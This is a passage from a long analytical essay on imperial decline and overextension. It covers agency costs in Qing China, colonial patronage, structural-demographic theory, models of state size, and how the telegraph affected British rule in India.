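In the model, an emperor sends officials to collect tax at a rate t. Each official adds a surcharge e, which he keeps. He extorts only from peasants, because the local gentry can complain to the capital. The peasants revolt if the total burden is more than they will bear, so the emperor must keep

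t + e ≤ r

where r is the highest burden the peasants will tolerate. The official chooses his surcharge to maximise

eY − q(e)U

where Y is the income of the peasants he taxes, q(e) is his chance of being caught and U is the punishment. He raises the surcharge until the extra income is no longer worth the extra risk, which happens when Y = q′(e)U.

In a large realm, news travels slowly and local conditions vary, so the emperor can't easily tell extortion from a reasonable local adjustment. Raising the surcharge then adds little to an official's chance of being caught, so officials take more. Since the tax and surcharge together can't exceed r, the emperor has to ask for less, and the treasury receives little even though the peasants pay heavily.

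Economic growth can make this worse. Suppose that peasants will tolerate a burden of 30 percent, and that an official's chance of being caught rises with the square of his surcharge. If the output of his district doubles, his best surcharge doubles too. (The numbers below are only for illustration.)

| | Close supervision | Weak supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | 5% | 12% |
| Highest safe tax | 25% | 18% |
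| Revenue from an output of 100 | 25 | 18 |
| Surcharge after output doubles | 10% | 24% |
| Highest safe tax after output doubles | 20% | 6% |
| Revenue from an output of 200 | 40 | 12 |

With close supervision, growth makes the emperor richer. With weak supervision, his revenue falls by a third although the economy is twice as large.

If an emperor with poor information punished corruption more harshly, he would also punish innocent officials, and honest people would stop applying. Paying officials enough to keep them honest is expensive. Sng gives the example of a collector who could extort $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of being caught. If the only penalty were losing his pay, he would need a salary of more than $4,000 to stay honest.

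Several pieces of evidence fit the model. Sng found that around 1820, Chinese prefectures further from Beijing had lower land tax per person and fewer counties for a given area. The county pattern held after Sng allowed for population density and left out prefectures more than 2,000 km away. It largely disappeared when he measured distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, which had been capitals under earlier dynasties, so the Qing probably hadn't just inherited it.

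Unification also seems to have thinned out the government. In the sixth century, three rival states in China had about 2,300 counties between them. Less than fifty years later, the Sui dynasty ruled the reunited country with 1,255.

The Qing state became poorer relative to the society it governed. In 1685, its tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population. That share fell to 5.4 percent by 1753 and 2.3 percent by 1848. Population growth explains part of the decline, but real revenue also fell after peaking in the early 1700s, while the economy was still growing.

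Meanwhile, officials made a lot of money. Sng cites an estimate that in the early 19th century an average magistrate, the official in charge of a county, collected 30,000 taels of silver a year on top of a salary and allowance of at most about 2,300. At that rate, China's 1,500 magistrates together took 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the state. They did this partly by undercounting the grain that peasants brought in as tax. By the early 19th century, ten measures might count as only five or six.

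The immediate cause of the fall in real revenue was inflation rather than corruption. The land tax was a fixed sum of silver for each plot, so it lost value as prices rose for much of the 18th century. Sng argues that the court didn't dare raise the tax because collectors would have turned a modest increase into a crushing one for the poor. That is plausible, but the evidence that corruption was growing is mostly anecdotal.

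Ma and Rubin, in *Paradox of Power*, explain low taxes differently. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate his officials' wealth, so he may do better to pay them little, ask for little tax and let them keep whatever else they collect. Poor monitoring then becomes useful, because he can't easily seize wealth he can't see. If Ma and Rubin are right, the emperors were weak partly by choice, and faster messages alone would not have changed that.

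Comparisons with smaller governments favour Sng's account. In *Asia's little divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) found that Japan, which was much smaller than China, had higher taxes and provided more public goods before 1850. After 1850, a huge rebellion forced the Chinese court to give provincial governors more power. The governors responded to the rebellion more effectively than Beijing had, as one would expect if smaller territories were easier to supervise. But Japan differed from China in many ways besides size, and the governors were acting in an emergency.

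Sng's model explains how a large empire could keep all its land while its government became less able to defend it. It doesn't explain why an empire stops growing, because Sng takes a unified China as his starting point.

### The governor's old schoolmate

In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) assembled data on 456 governors in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966, which make it possible to compare the same governor under different superiors. Governors served for six years, but their superior in London, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, changed about every three, so a governor could gain or lose a connection to his superior during a posting. Xu counted the two men as connected if they had common ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university.

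Until 1930, the Secretary of State could appoint whomever he liked. The same governor earned 10 percent more when he was connected to the Secretary, because he got a better-paid colony. Within the same colony, the same governor raised 4 percent less revenue a year and invested less when he was connected. Much of the revenue shortfall came from trade tax exemptions, which, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, went to the settler elite. A reform in 1930 put appointments under an independent board, and both gaps disappeared.

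The 4 percent measures only the difference between connected and unconnected governors. London had trouble supervising both, so the full agency cost of a distant empire was higher. Xu also leaves out India, which a different ministry ran. But the reform shows that a large empire could reduce at least one kind of agency cost without giving up any territory. Most of Britain's colonies became independent within a few decades anyway, so this form of favouritism can't have been what held the empire together or broke it up.

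### More administrators, smaller returns

Even honest officials depend on other people to produce their food. In *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, Taagepera and Nemčok divide a population into producers and coordinators, who organise and govern the producers. They propose that the share of coordinators keeps rising after an empire reaches its full size, until the empire collapses. If the share rose from 5 to 20 percent, for example, the number of producers supporting each coordinator would fall from 19 to 4.

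The anthropologist Joseph Tainter suggests why a society might let this happen. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011), he argues that societies usually become more complex to solve problems. A new tax office or a larger army may be worth its cost at first. But societies tend to use the easiest solutions early, so later ones cost more and achieve less. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* sums up his theory that societies collapse in response to "declining marginal returns on investment in complexity".

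Rome is Tainter's main example. In an interview, *Fragile, impermanent things*, he says the empire met the crises of the third century with a bigger government and a bigger, more complex army. Peasants paid for both, and the spending only preserved what Rome already had. Rome could not simply cut the spending, because the crises were real.

However, Rome expanded its army partly because of invasions, so much of the rising cost of maintaining an empire may have come from defending it against enemies. Pressure from outside can therefore drive Tainter's mechanism, even though the mechanism works within a society.

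The prediction of a growing share of coordinators doesn't fit Qing China very well. The number of counties hardly changed while the population roughly tripled, so the average magistrate went from governing about 100,000 people in 1700 to nearly 300,000 in 1850. By that measure, China suffered from too little administration. The share might well have risen if clerks, tax collectors and unemployed degree-holders are also counted as coordinators. But the theory is hard to test if researchers can choose whom to count after seeing the result.

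### Too many candidates

China's unemployed degree-holders are central to another theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory, and Peter Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov extended it. The theory goes roughly like this:

1. Peace and good harvests let the population grow faster than the supply of farmland.
2. Ordinary people become poorer, while landowners and merchants gain from cheap labour and high rents.
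3. More families can afford to prepare their sons for high office, but the number of offices stays about the same.
4. The state's costs grow faster than its revenue.
5. Disappointed members of the elite lead discontented peasants against a government that can't afford to stop them.

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) tested structural-demographic theory on the Qing. In 1691, 2,500 candidates took the metropolitan examination, a main route to high office, and 6.2 percent passed. In 1850 there were 6,000 candidates, and 3.5 percent passed. The Taiping Rebellion, in which more than 20 million people died, began that year. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations four times, and a cousin who helped lead it had failed five times.

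The government made the competition worse by selling degrees to raise money. It sold more than 315,000 between 1820 and 1850, which increased the number of people who expected a post.

Orlandi and colleagues combined the pressures into a political stress index:

stress = popular hardship × elite competition × fiscal distress

The index multiplies three measures. Hardship is measured by the shortage of farmland per person, elite competition by the shortage of top degrees per person, and fiscal distress by the government's deficit relative to its revenue. Because the measures are multiplied, the index treats each pressure as more dangerous when the others are high. The index rose before internal wars became common, and its level in one decade helped to predict the number of internal wars in the next. Foreign wars, droughts and famines did not help to predict that number.

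This is decent evidence that serious internal trouble began before foreign powers defeated the Qing, but two of the index's three parts mostly track population growth, because farmland and the number of top degrees changed much less than the population did. Multiplying those two parts comes close to squaring the population. Any other process that grew with the population, including the corruption in Sng's model, might have predicted rebellions about as well. The test also has only 28 decades of data, and many things in China rose or fell steadily over that period.

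The third part of the index isn't purely internal either, because foreign wars and the indemnities that followed them increased the deficit. And the pass rates don't follow the dynasty's fortunes closely. The share of candidates who passed the metropolitan examination was 5.2 percent in 1742, when the Qing were thriving, and 5.5 percent in 1890, about two decades before the dynasty fell.

The theory may also apply only to agrarian societies. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) considers it supported for the pre-industrial past but found that it did not fit American data from 1940 to 2016. Elite incomes rose as wages fell relative to the size of the economy, whereas the theory predicts that elite incomes should eventually fall as the number of elites grows.

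### Solidarity and comfort

A much older theory comes from Ibn Khaldun, a 14th-century North African historian. He thought dynasties rose through *asabiyya*, the solidarity that makes members of a group willing to fight for one another. Life in the desert strengthened it, because people there survived only by relying on their kin. A group with strong solidarity could conquer a rich, settled region, but that solidarity weakened as its leaders' grandchildren grew up in palaces. Rulers pushed their own kinsmen aside, hired soldiers to replace them and raised taxes to pay for it all. Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty lasted about three generations of forty years each before a more united group from the desert replaced it.

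Three such generations make 120 years, close to Taagepera's median of 130 years for large polities. But if most empires had followed this schedule, few would have ended within 50 years or lasted beyond 300, and many did.

Cohesion is also hard to measure separately from success. A historian who knows that a dynasty fell can always find luxury and quarrels at its court, but would probably find as much of both at the court of a dynasty that survived.

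Some of the advantages that Ibn Khaldun's followers attribute to solidarity have more practical explanations. Steppe herders learned to ride and shoot as part of their daily work, whereas a farming state had to pay men to practise. The Mongol army would also have held together better than a Chinese one even if its men were no more loyal, because a Mongol soldier who deserted in the middle of China had nowhere to go, while a Chinese conscript could slip home in time for the harvest.

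Ibn Khaldun's theory also needs somebody outside the empire. Comfort weakens the ruling group, but another group from the margins has to overthrow it.

### Two empires with few rivals

Rome's only large neighbour in the second century was Parthia, and Roman armies captured its capital three times between 116 and 198. Yet Rome had nearly stopped growing. The emperor Trajan conquered Dacia in 106 and Mesopotamia a decade later, but Mesopotamia soon revolted and his successor Hadrian gave it up in 117. Later emperors added little beyond northern Mesopotamia.

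The second-century historian Appian claimed to have seen envoys from poor peoples beyond the frontier offer themselves as subjects, and said the emperor refused them because they would be of no use to him. Appian admired the empire and may have exaggerated, but his account suggests that Rome turned down some land because it wasn't worth governing.

Rome doesn't seem to have weakened much until the 160s, half a century after its expansion slowed. Then a deadly epidemic spread through the empire and Germanic peoples crossed the Danube, some of them reaching Italy. In 175, Avidius Cassius, a general who had defeated the Parthians, declared himself emperor. An emperor could have good reason to fear his best generals more than any foreign enemy, even though sidelining them weakened the army. But the epidemic, the invasions and the revolt came so close together that it is hard to show Rome was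 already decaying before it met a serious challenge.

The Qing case is clearer. The dynasty more than doubled the territory held by its predecessor, the Ming, and destroyed its last great steppe rival in the 1750s, after which its expansion largely ended. Campaigns in Burma in the 1760s and Vietnam in the 1780s failed, which showed that much smaller neighbours could still stop a Chinese army far from Beijing, but neither country threatened China itself.

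| | Rome | Qing China |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion largely over | 117 | About 1760 |
| Early signs of weakness | Revolt of 175, after epidemic and invasion | Falling real tax revenue from the early 1700s, large revolts from 1786 |
| Serious outside challenge | Germanic invasions from the 160s, Sasanian Persia from the 220s | Britain from 1839 |

The White Lotus revolt took place in the highlands of central China between 1796 and 1804, according to Sng. Orlandi and colleagues put the cost of suppressing it at about 53 million taels. The government's total silver spending in 1766 was about 41 million. So the Qing had stopped growing and begun to weaken decades before Britain attacked.

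Orlandi and colleagues find, however, that the government's revenue generally exceeded its spending until 1840. This is compatible with Sng's figures, because a state can balance its budget by doing less. The garrison of Guangdong, the province around Canton, fell from 72,565 soldiers in 1764 to 68,322 in 1849, while the province's population more than tripled between 1766 and 1820 alone.

Sng argues that complacency didn't cause such cuts. He quotes the Qianlong emperor worrying about coastal defence after a British embassy in 1793, and the Daoguang emperor complaining in 1834 that Chinese forts had failed to stop two British warships. But the reduction in Guangdong was nearly complete by 1785, before either remark. An empire that had just eliminated its most dangerous enemy had less reason to pay for soldiers. A lack of rivals may therefore have caused some of the weakness that looks like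 decay.

Both empires lasted long after they stopped growing, so any decay from within was slow. The western Roman Empire lasted more than three centuries after Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia, and the Qing lasted about 150 years after defeating the Dzungars.

### Why decay might need a rival

The economist Robin Hanson thinks decay is normal. He observes in *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that organisms, firms, software and empires tend to improve for a while and then decline, whereas whole biospheres and competitive industries keep improving. In his account, biospheres and industries can do so because evolution and competition replace the members that have decayed. Another post, *More than death fear decay*, argues that preventing rot probably always takes substantial resources, so a lineage survives only if it has used them to keep something from rotting, even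 though each individual dies.

A constant risk of ending doesn't rule out decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson cites research which found that a firm's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age, but that older firms grow more slowly.

Luck could produce a similar pattern without any decay. An exceptional general may build an empire that his more ordinary heirs can't keep, as Alexander probably did. But luck alone poorly explains the decline of empires that survived for centuries. Conquest also brings taxpayers and soldiers, which should help even a mediocre successor, so something must reduce the benefits of being large.

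Success may discourage rulers from experimenting. An empire whose army and tax system work well has much more to lose by changing them than a small state on its frontier does. The management scholar Clayton Christensen described how established companies lose to newcomers in this way, often because they ignore customers who bring in little profit. Rome's frontier is a loose parallel. Germanic peoples lived on land that was too poor for Rome to annex, learned Roman methods, and later used them against Rome.

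An empire could also collapse instead of declining gradually if exploitation from within lagged behind its growth. A young empire may grow quickly because its founders know their officials personally and all of them depend on winning. Once its survival seems assured, an official gains more by defeating colleagues than enemies, but the people who exploit the system take time to multiply. By the time they have, the empire may be larger than it can support with so many of them. If exploitation rose immediately with size, the empire would stop growing at the largest size it could sustain.

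But an empire can weaken for a long time before it ends. Suppose an empire starts with a strength of 100 and loses 0.5 percent of its remaining strength each year. A neighbour with a constant strength of 40 would overtake it after about 183 years, and one with a strength of 20 after about 321. With no neighbours, the empire could keep weakening without anyone conquering it. Hanson thinks a badly decayed organization could last for a very long time if it faced no outside competition and suppressed internal dissent.

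But an empire can also produce its own challengers. The Taiping rebellion began inside Qing China, and in 1853 the rebels captured Nanjing and ran a rival state from there for eleven years, with their own army and officials. The Qing recovered the city only by relying on armies that provincial leaders had raised, which left the court with less control over the provinces.

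## Is overextension an internal or an external limit?

An empire is overextended when it holds more territory or commitments than its resources can sustain. The cause may be internal, such as governors keeping more of the taxes, or external, such as a stronger neighbour making the frontier more expensive to guard. The treasury runs short in both cases, so a shortage of money isn't enough to tell which kind of limit the empire has reached.

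### Expanding until it stops paying

In *Growth and Expansion* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a state expands until the marginal cost of going further equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. Early conquests help pay for later ones, and if that continued indefinitely, one state would end up ruling everybody. Gilpin thought this hadn't happened because expansion eventually becomes more expensive and less rewarding.

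Gilpin's reasons include both internal and external limits. Deserts, disease and distance make conquest harder, as in Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, and other states form alliances against the one that is growing. Outlying regions start to think they would do better alone, and a comfortable elite becomes less willing to take risks. Gilpin also cites the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that an empire's costs grow geometrically with its size while its resources grow only arithmetically. Elvin concluded that a larger state has to outdo its neighbours by more to survive. By that reasoning, even an internal cost matters more when the neighbours are strong.

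Gilpin also expected a leading state to run into trouble after it stopped expanding. Rivals copy its techniques, weapons become more expensive, and people want to consume more as they grow richer, which leaves less to invest. He quotes an estimate that the United States in the 1950s and early 1960s spent 50 to 100 times as much on its armed forces, in real terms, as Britain did in the 1860s. But the American economy was also far larger. Gilpin concedes that military power had come to take a smaller share of national income in modern times, so the tendency he describes has large exceptions.

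His rule about marginal costs is hard to test. No historian has the accounts to work out what one more province would have cost Rome, and whenever an empire stopped growing, one can always say the next province wasn't worth having. The rule is more useful for working out how different costs combine.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an empire is a circle with a radius of R kilometres and its capital at the centre. Each square kilometre yields b in taxes and costs c to govern for every kilometre between it and the capital. Each kilometre of frontier costs d to defend against rivals.

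Widening the circle by one kilometre adds about 2πR square kilometres of land. That land yields 2πRb and costs 2πR × cR to govern. The frontier also gets 2π kilometres longer, which costs 2πd. Expansion stops paying when the gain equals the two costs, which simplifies to

cR² − bR + d = 0

The larger solution is the best radius:

R = (b + √(b² − 4cd)) / 2c

Josselin (2010), in lecture notes on the economics of the state, gives the same rule for a ruler who keeps whatever revenue is left after paying for control. With b = 10, the results are:

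| Situation | c | d | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 km |
| Rivals | 0.01 | 1,600 | 800 km |
| Control costs halve, no rivals | 0.005 | 0 | 2,000 km |
| Control costs halve, same rivals | 0.005 | 1,600 | about 1,825 km |
| Control costs halve, frontier costs double | 0.005 | 3,200 | 1,600 km |

If its rivals vanished, the second empire would grow from 800 to 1,000 km, where control costs would stop it. If control became cheaper instead, the empire would grow much more, although its rivals could take back part of the gain by improving their own armies.

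The radius greatly understates the damage that rivals do. The empire's surplus, meaning its taxes minus all its costs, is

π(bR² − ⅔cR³ − 2dR)

Rivals reduce the best radius by only a fifth, to 800 km, but they reduce the surplus by 87 percent. The empire is still large, but it has little left over for a bad harvest or a civil war. If it expands beyond 800 km, every new kilometre loses money, and at about 1,040 km the surplus is gone.

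An empire with so little margin can fail for several reasons. It can't cover its costs at any radius if either frontier costs or control costs rise by more than about 17 percent, or if the yield of the land falls by more than 8 percent. The same is true if frontier and control costs each rise by 10 percent, although the empire could have survived either increase alone. In that case, the question of whether rivals or control costs brought it down has no single answer, because removing either increase would have saved it.

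The example favours internal limits in one respect. An empire's area grows with the square of its radius, but its frontier grows only in proportion to the radius. If control cost nothing, a fixed cost per kilometre of frontier would never stop a large empire from growing. For rivals to stop it on their own, the cost per kilometre would have to rise steeply as the empire grew, which might happen if more and more states allied against it.

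### When rivals make states larger

Rivals can also compete for the same land. *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations*, by the economist David Friedman (1977), proposes that territory goes to the state that would gain the most revenue from it after collection costs. A border therefore depends on what the land is worth to the states on both sides. The abstract, quoted on the blog Isegoria, predicts that states that get their revenue from trade should be large and those that get it from land rents should be small.

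A trade route is worth more to one ruler than its halves are to two. Suppose 100 merchants would use a free road, and one gives up for every coin added to the toll. A single ruler does best by charging 50 coins, which leaves 50 merchants and brings in 2,500 coins. If two rulers each hold half the road and set their tolls separately, each charges about 33 coins. The full trip then costs about 67 coins, so only 33 merchants remain, and the rulers collect about 2,222 coins between them. Farmland is different, because the rent from one valley doesn't depend on who owns the next.

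Unlike farmland, workers can leave, so Friedman predicts that states that tax labour will close their borders or have a single culture. People are less likely to move somewhere with a foreign language and customs.

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore built a different model, in which the benefits of scale compete with differences in what people want. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, a large country can share the cost of government among more taxpayers, but its population is more diverse, so more people dislike what the government provides. The model puts everyone on a line, where a person's position stands for both location and preferences. In a simple version, the average cost per person in a country of size s is

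k/s + as/4

where k is the fixed cost of government, a is how much people mind being far from the centre, and s/4 is their average distance from it. The cost is lowest at

s = 2√(k/a)

A foreign threat can make the best size of a state larger or smaller, depending on whether the cost of defence grows with the state. If the threat quadruples the fixed cost of government, the best size doubles, because a larger population can share the cost of something the state would need anyway, such as a navy. Rivals made the empire smaller in the worked example because defence got more expensive as the state grew, as it does with a long land frontier.

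Alesina and Spolaore's model in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* implies that countries should break up when international conflict becomes less likely. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within about three years of the end of the Cold War. But these cases are only loosely independent, because the collapse of communist rule affected all three. The model also implies that the new, smaller countries may fight more regional wars, so the world saves less on defence than expected.

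The evidence for economies of scale is mixed. In a review of *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, Friedman notes that government spending takes a smaller share of output in larger countries on average. Schooling shows this pattern, though even a small country has many schools and should gain little from being larger. Defence, where economies of scale are much more plausible, does not show a statistically significant saving. Friedman adds that this is a poor test, because a country that can buy defence more cheaply may buy more of it.

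The model's other predictions apply more to modern countries than to empires. One is that democracy leads to secessions, since people at the edges can vote to leave, which an emperor's subjects could not do. Another is that freer trade makes small countries more viable, since they can sell to foreign markets. Alesina and Spolaore's version for dictators assumes that a ruler needs the support of only part of the population, which makes states too large. Friedman replies that a ruler who has to keep everyone contented enough not to revolt would end up with states as small as those under democracy. So the model can produce large or small states, depending on how much of a threat discontented subjects pose to the ruler.

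### Kennedy's forecasts

The historian Paul Kennedy popularized the idea of overextension in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. He argued that military power depends on economic strength and that economies grow at different rates, so no state remains the most powerful forever. A leading power tends to keep commitments it took on when its share of the world economy was larger.

A country can decline relative to a rival while still getting richer. If its economy grows by 2 percent a year and the rival's by 4 percent, its size relative to the rival halves in about 36 years. We can't determine from the ratio of the two economies whether to blame the rival's growth, which is an external cause, or the country's own slower growth, which is an internal one.

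Kennedy's chapter *The United States* describes "imperial overstretch" as the risk that American interests and obligations had become far larger than the country's power to defend them all at once. In 1985 the United States had 520,000 service members abroad, more than the British Empire had overseas in peacetime at the height of its power. The United States had roughly the same obligations as 25 years earlier, but smaller shares of the world's output and military spending. Weapons had also become more expensive. In its first term, the Reagan administration spent over 75 percent more on new aircraft than the Carter administration but got only 9 percent more planes.

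Kennedy is more cautious in this chapter than its reputation suggests. He thought the United States was unlikely to have to defend everything at once, and counted western Europe, Japan and possibly China as potential allies. He also thought that Soviet problems were much worse than American ones, and that a loosely organised society would adjust more easily than a rigid one.

| Country | Kennedy's expectation in 1987 | What happened |
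|---|---|---|
| United States | Relative decline, with a good chance of adjusting | Became the only superpower in the 1990s, then faced a rising China |
| Soviet Union | Greater difficulties than the United States, and less ability to adjust | Dissolved in 1991 |
| Japan | A future great power | Rapid growth ended around 1991 |
| China | A future great power | Became the main challenger to the United States |

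Kennedy was right about China and right that the Soviet Union was in more trouble than the United States, but he did not predict that the Soviet Union would be gone within five years. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) recalls that when the original book appeared, the Soviet Union still seemed secure and Japan's rise seemed assured. He thinks the book might no longer have been timely if it had come out three years later.

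America's recovery in the 1990s also exposes a gap in Kennedy's argument, because a forecast based on one country's burdens can fail when another country changes. The United States overcame its overstretch while keeping most of its alliances, which became much easier to defend after its main rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed. Kennedy still expects the leading power to change eventually, but he gives no date, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong.

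### Collins and the Soviet collapse

The sociologist Randall Collins came closer to predicting the Soviet collapse. According to Sanderson (1995), Collins wrote an essay around 1980 predicting that the Soviet empire would collapse because it was overextended, and published it in a book in 1986.

Collins used a few general principles about geography and resources. As Welsh summarises them on his blog, states tend to expand if they and their allies have more resources. States on the edge of a region also tend to expand, because they have fewer directions to defend. The Soviet Union had fewer resources than its Western opponents. It also sat in the middle of Eurasia, with more borders to guard than they had, especially once China became hostile.

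Both conditions depend on rivals, but Collins also had to explain how outside pressure could bring down a government. In his later book *Macrohistory*, as Stanford University Press describes it, revolutions begin at the top, when the state comes under financial strain. Foreign commitments drain the treasury, and the regime then breaks down at home without an invasion.

Collins's critics argue that the Soviet Union's domestic problems came first. *Macrohistory*, a Russian critique that shares its title with his book, points out that the economy had stagnated and the army had decayed before the obvious failures in foreign policy. This order of events counts against a purely geopolitical explanation, but less than it seems to, because decades of military competition could have weakened the economy long before the Soviet Union lost any territory.

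The Soviet leadership seems to have recognised the strain fairly early. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* quotes research that found Moscow had capped the growth of military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Moscow had claimed the right to send troops into allied countries since crushing the Czechoslovak reform movement in 1968, but during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues privately ruled out doing so because they thought it beyond their means.

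Sanderson accepted that Collins had made the forecast but thought its success might be partly luck. One correct prediction is weak support for a general theory. The Soviet Union's central position can't explain when it declined, because Russia had been a large power with many borders for centuries. Changes in resources and in China's loyalties are more likely explanations. Still, Collins's theory specified the mechanism in advance, unlike most explanations of imperial decline.

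### Why states expand too far

Some rulers clearly expanded well past the best size. By the middle of 1942, Japan was fighting China, the United States and the British Empire, whose combined resources were several times its own. Gilpin's rule alone can't explain such cases, because it implies that rulers stop at the best size and become overextended only through bad luck or later changes.

In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder compared three explanations of such cases: that the international situation forced states to expand, that leaders misjudged that situation, and that coalitions at home pushed for expansion. He studied Germany in the early twentieth century, Japan between the wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States during the Cold War. He concluded that coalitions at home explained overexpansion best.

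Brown's notes, *Snyder*, set out the argument that expansion may hurt a country as a whole while enriching a few groups. Snyder argues that those groups get their way through logrolling, in which they support one another's projects.

Suppose a country has five equally large interest groups, three of which form the government. Each of the three wants a different conquest, which would be worth 7 to that group and cost 10, and all five groups would split the cost equally. If the three agree to carry out all the conquests, each governing group gains 7 and pays 6. The other two groups pay 6 each and gain nothing, and the country loses 9 overall. Each governing group would have preferred only its own conquest, but none could have got it without supporting the others.

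The coalition then has to persuade everyone else to support the policy. Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's “Myths of Empire” (1)* describes how military and heavy-industry interests spread stories of encirclement and persecution. Even if none of these groups wants a major war, their combined propaganda can make the public more aggressive than any of them intended, and leaders may come to believe the propaganda.

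In this account, overextension has an internal cause. It starts with powerful groups in the capital, not with distance or the difficulty of controlling distant officials, so faster messages would not prevent it. The damage still depends on rivals. Without strong opponents, a coalition that votes for three conquests may end up with a large and wasteful empire, while the same policy in 1914 or 1941 could bring several great powers into a war against it.

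### Pulling back

An overextended state might also recover by giving up territory. In the worked example, an empire that had grown to 1,000 km without rivals would lose 96 percent of its surplus if rivals then raised the cost of the frontier to 1,600 per kilometre. Withdrawing to 800 km would more than triple the remaining surplus.

Gilpin doubted that many declining powers would take this course. Retreat signals weakness, so allies may look for a new protector and rivals may ask for more. Yet MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline*, compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power went through acute relative decline, and found that most of these powers retrenched, that retrenchment often worked, and that those that retrenched fared markedly better than the rest. According to the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the declining states typically shifted burdens to allies,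 cut military spending and personnel, and avoided disputes that might lead to war.

MacDonald and Parent also found that earlier writers had exaggerated how much democracies, bureaucracies and interest groups obstruct retrenchment. The speed of a state's decline better predicted how far it pulled back. This weakens any general claim that domestic coalitions keep great powers overextended, though a coalition could still cause a state to overextend.

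The comparison doesn't prove that retrenchment caused the better results. A state with friendly neighbours can cut its army more safely, and it would probably have done better anyway. Thompson, Haynes and colleagues debated the findings with MacDonald and Parent in *Decline and Retrenchment* (2012). Eighteen cases are also too few to separate the effects of policy, geography and luck, and all date from the age of railways and telegraphs. Earlier examples, such as Hadrian's withdrawal from Mesopotamia, are scattered.

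Britain before the First World War shows how a power could retrench without losing land. By the 1890s, according to Gilpin, it faced new competitors on every continent while its industrial growth was slowing. It accepted American primacy in the Caribbean, allied with Japan and settled colonial disputes with France and Russia. These agreements reduced the number of enemies it might have to fight at once and let it concentrate its navy against Germany. The empire kept growing until after the war.

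## What happened after the telegraph and the railway?

A submarine cable joined Britain to India in 1870. The British Empire was still growing half a century later, but within another half-century it had nearly disappeared. If slow communication limited the size of empires, they should have become easier to hold in these years, because messages and armies had never sped up so much. The period is the closest thing we have to a historical experiment on that limit, though much else changed at the same time.

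### London and India

Communication with India sped up in several steps, which Headrick (2010) traces in *A Double-Edged Sword*.

| Period | Fastest regular route | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
| 1850s | Steamers, with a land crossing in Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 1865 | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | Just over 6 days |
| 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours |
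| About 1900 | Submarine cable | 1 to 2 hours |

Some messages were faster still. When the cable opened, The Spectator reported that a telegram from Simla, in the Himalayan foothills, had reached Washington in 40 minutes.

Messages became more than a thousand times faster, but soldiers' travel sped up much less. In 1913 the voyage from England to Bombay took 21 days, or 13 if a passenger took the train to southern Italy and sailed from there. These journeys were roughly six to fourteen times as fast as the voyage under sail. By Marchetti and Ausubel's rule that empires stop growing 14 days' travel from the capital, India had only just come within London's reach, 34 years before Britain left in 1947.

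The telegraph helped the British inside India before it connected India to London. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, wrote in 1854 that his government could send messages in a day that had once taken a month. When a large rebellion broke out in 1857, the news took 40 days to reach London, but British commanders in India could already coordinate by telegraph. The correspondent of *The Times* thought that the commander-in-chief's force would have been half as effective without it. Another reason the British won was that the revolt never spread to Bengal or to the south and west.

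Before the telegraph, a governor often had to act first and explain himself a year later. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India while the East India Company's directors in London objected to the expense. Slow messages did not stop the empire from growing and may have helped it, because nobody in London could restrain an ambitious governor in time.

The British government expected the telegraph to give it much more control over its possessions, according to Rathva's *Strategic Implementation of the Telegraph in India*. The Hindu describes how London tightened its control of the Indian administration and officials lost some of their freedom to challenge the political order. The evidence on governors is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that the telegraph reduced one kind of agency cost. It also let London block political concessions as easily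 as unauthorised wars, which presumably made things harder for officials who hoped to win Indians over.

### Who else used the network

Persian and Roman rulers reserved their couriers for official business. Britain opened its network to the public because cables and mail steamers cost more than its government could pay. A telegram to London remained a luxury, but a sixteen-word message within India cost one rupee, which the Indian middle class could afford. By 1900 India had almost 13,000 post offices and nearly 5,000 telegraph offices.

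Opponents of British rule also used the railway, post and telegraph. In 1904 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced that he would divide the province of Bengal in two. Protesters there began boycotting British goods, and the movement spread to other parts of India as news travelled by post and telegraph. The rebels of 1857 had never built a comparable movement. Mohandas Gandhi later toured the country by train, and the Indian National Congress kept in touch with its regional offices by letter and telegram.

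The network also depended on the people it was supposed to help govern. Telegraph employees went on strike in 1908, and the strike spread by telegraph through India and Burma. The government tried to censor nationalist newspapers, but it had too few staff to read them all, and Headrick thinks most of its employees sympathised with the nationalists. In 1942, Congress supporters cut telegraph wires during a campaign to make the British leave, and Britain needed harsh military rule to hold India until the end of the war.

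Headrick concludes that the new media made nationalism possible in a country as large and varied as India. That is plausible, but colonies didn't always need such media to leave an empire. Most of France's colonies in sub-Saharan Africa became independent in 1960, including Chad and Niger, which had no railways.

### States began to shrink

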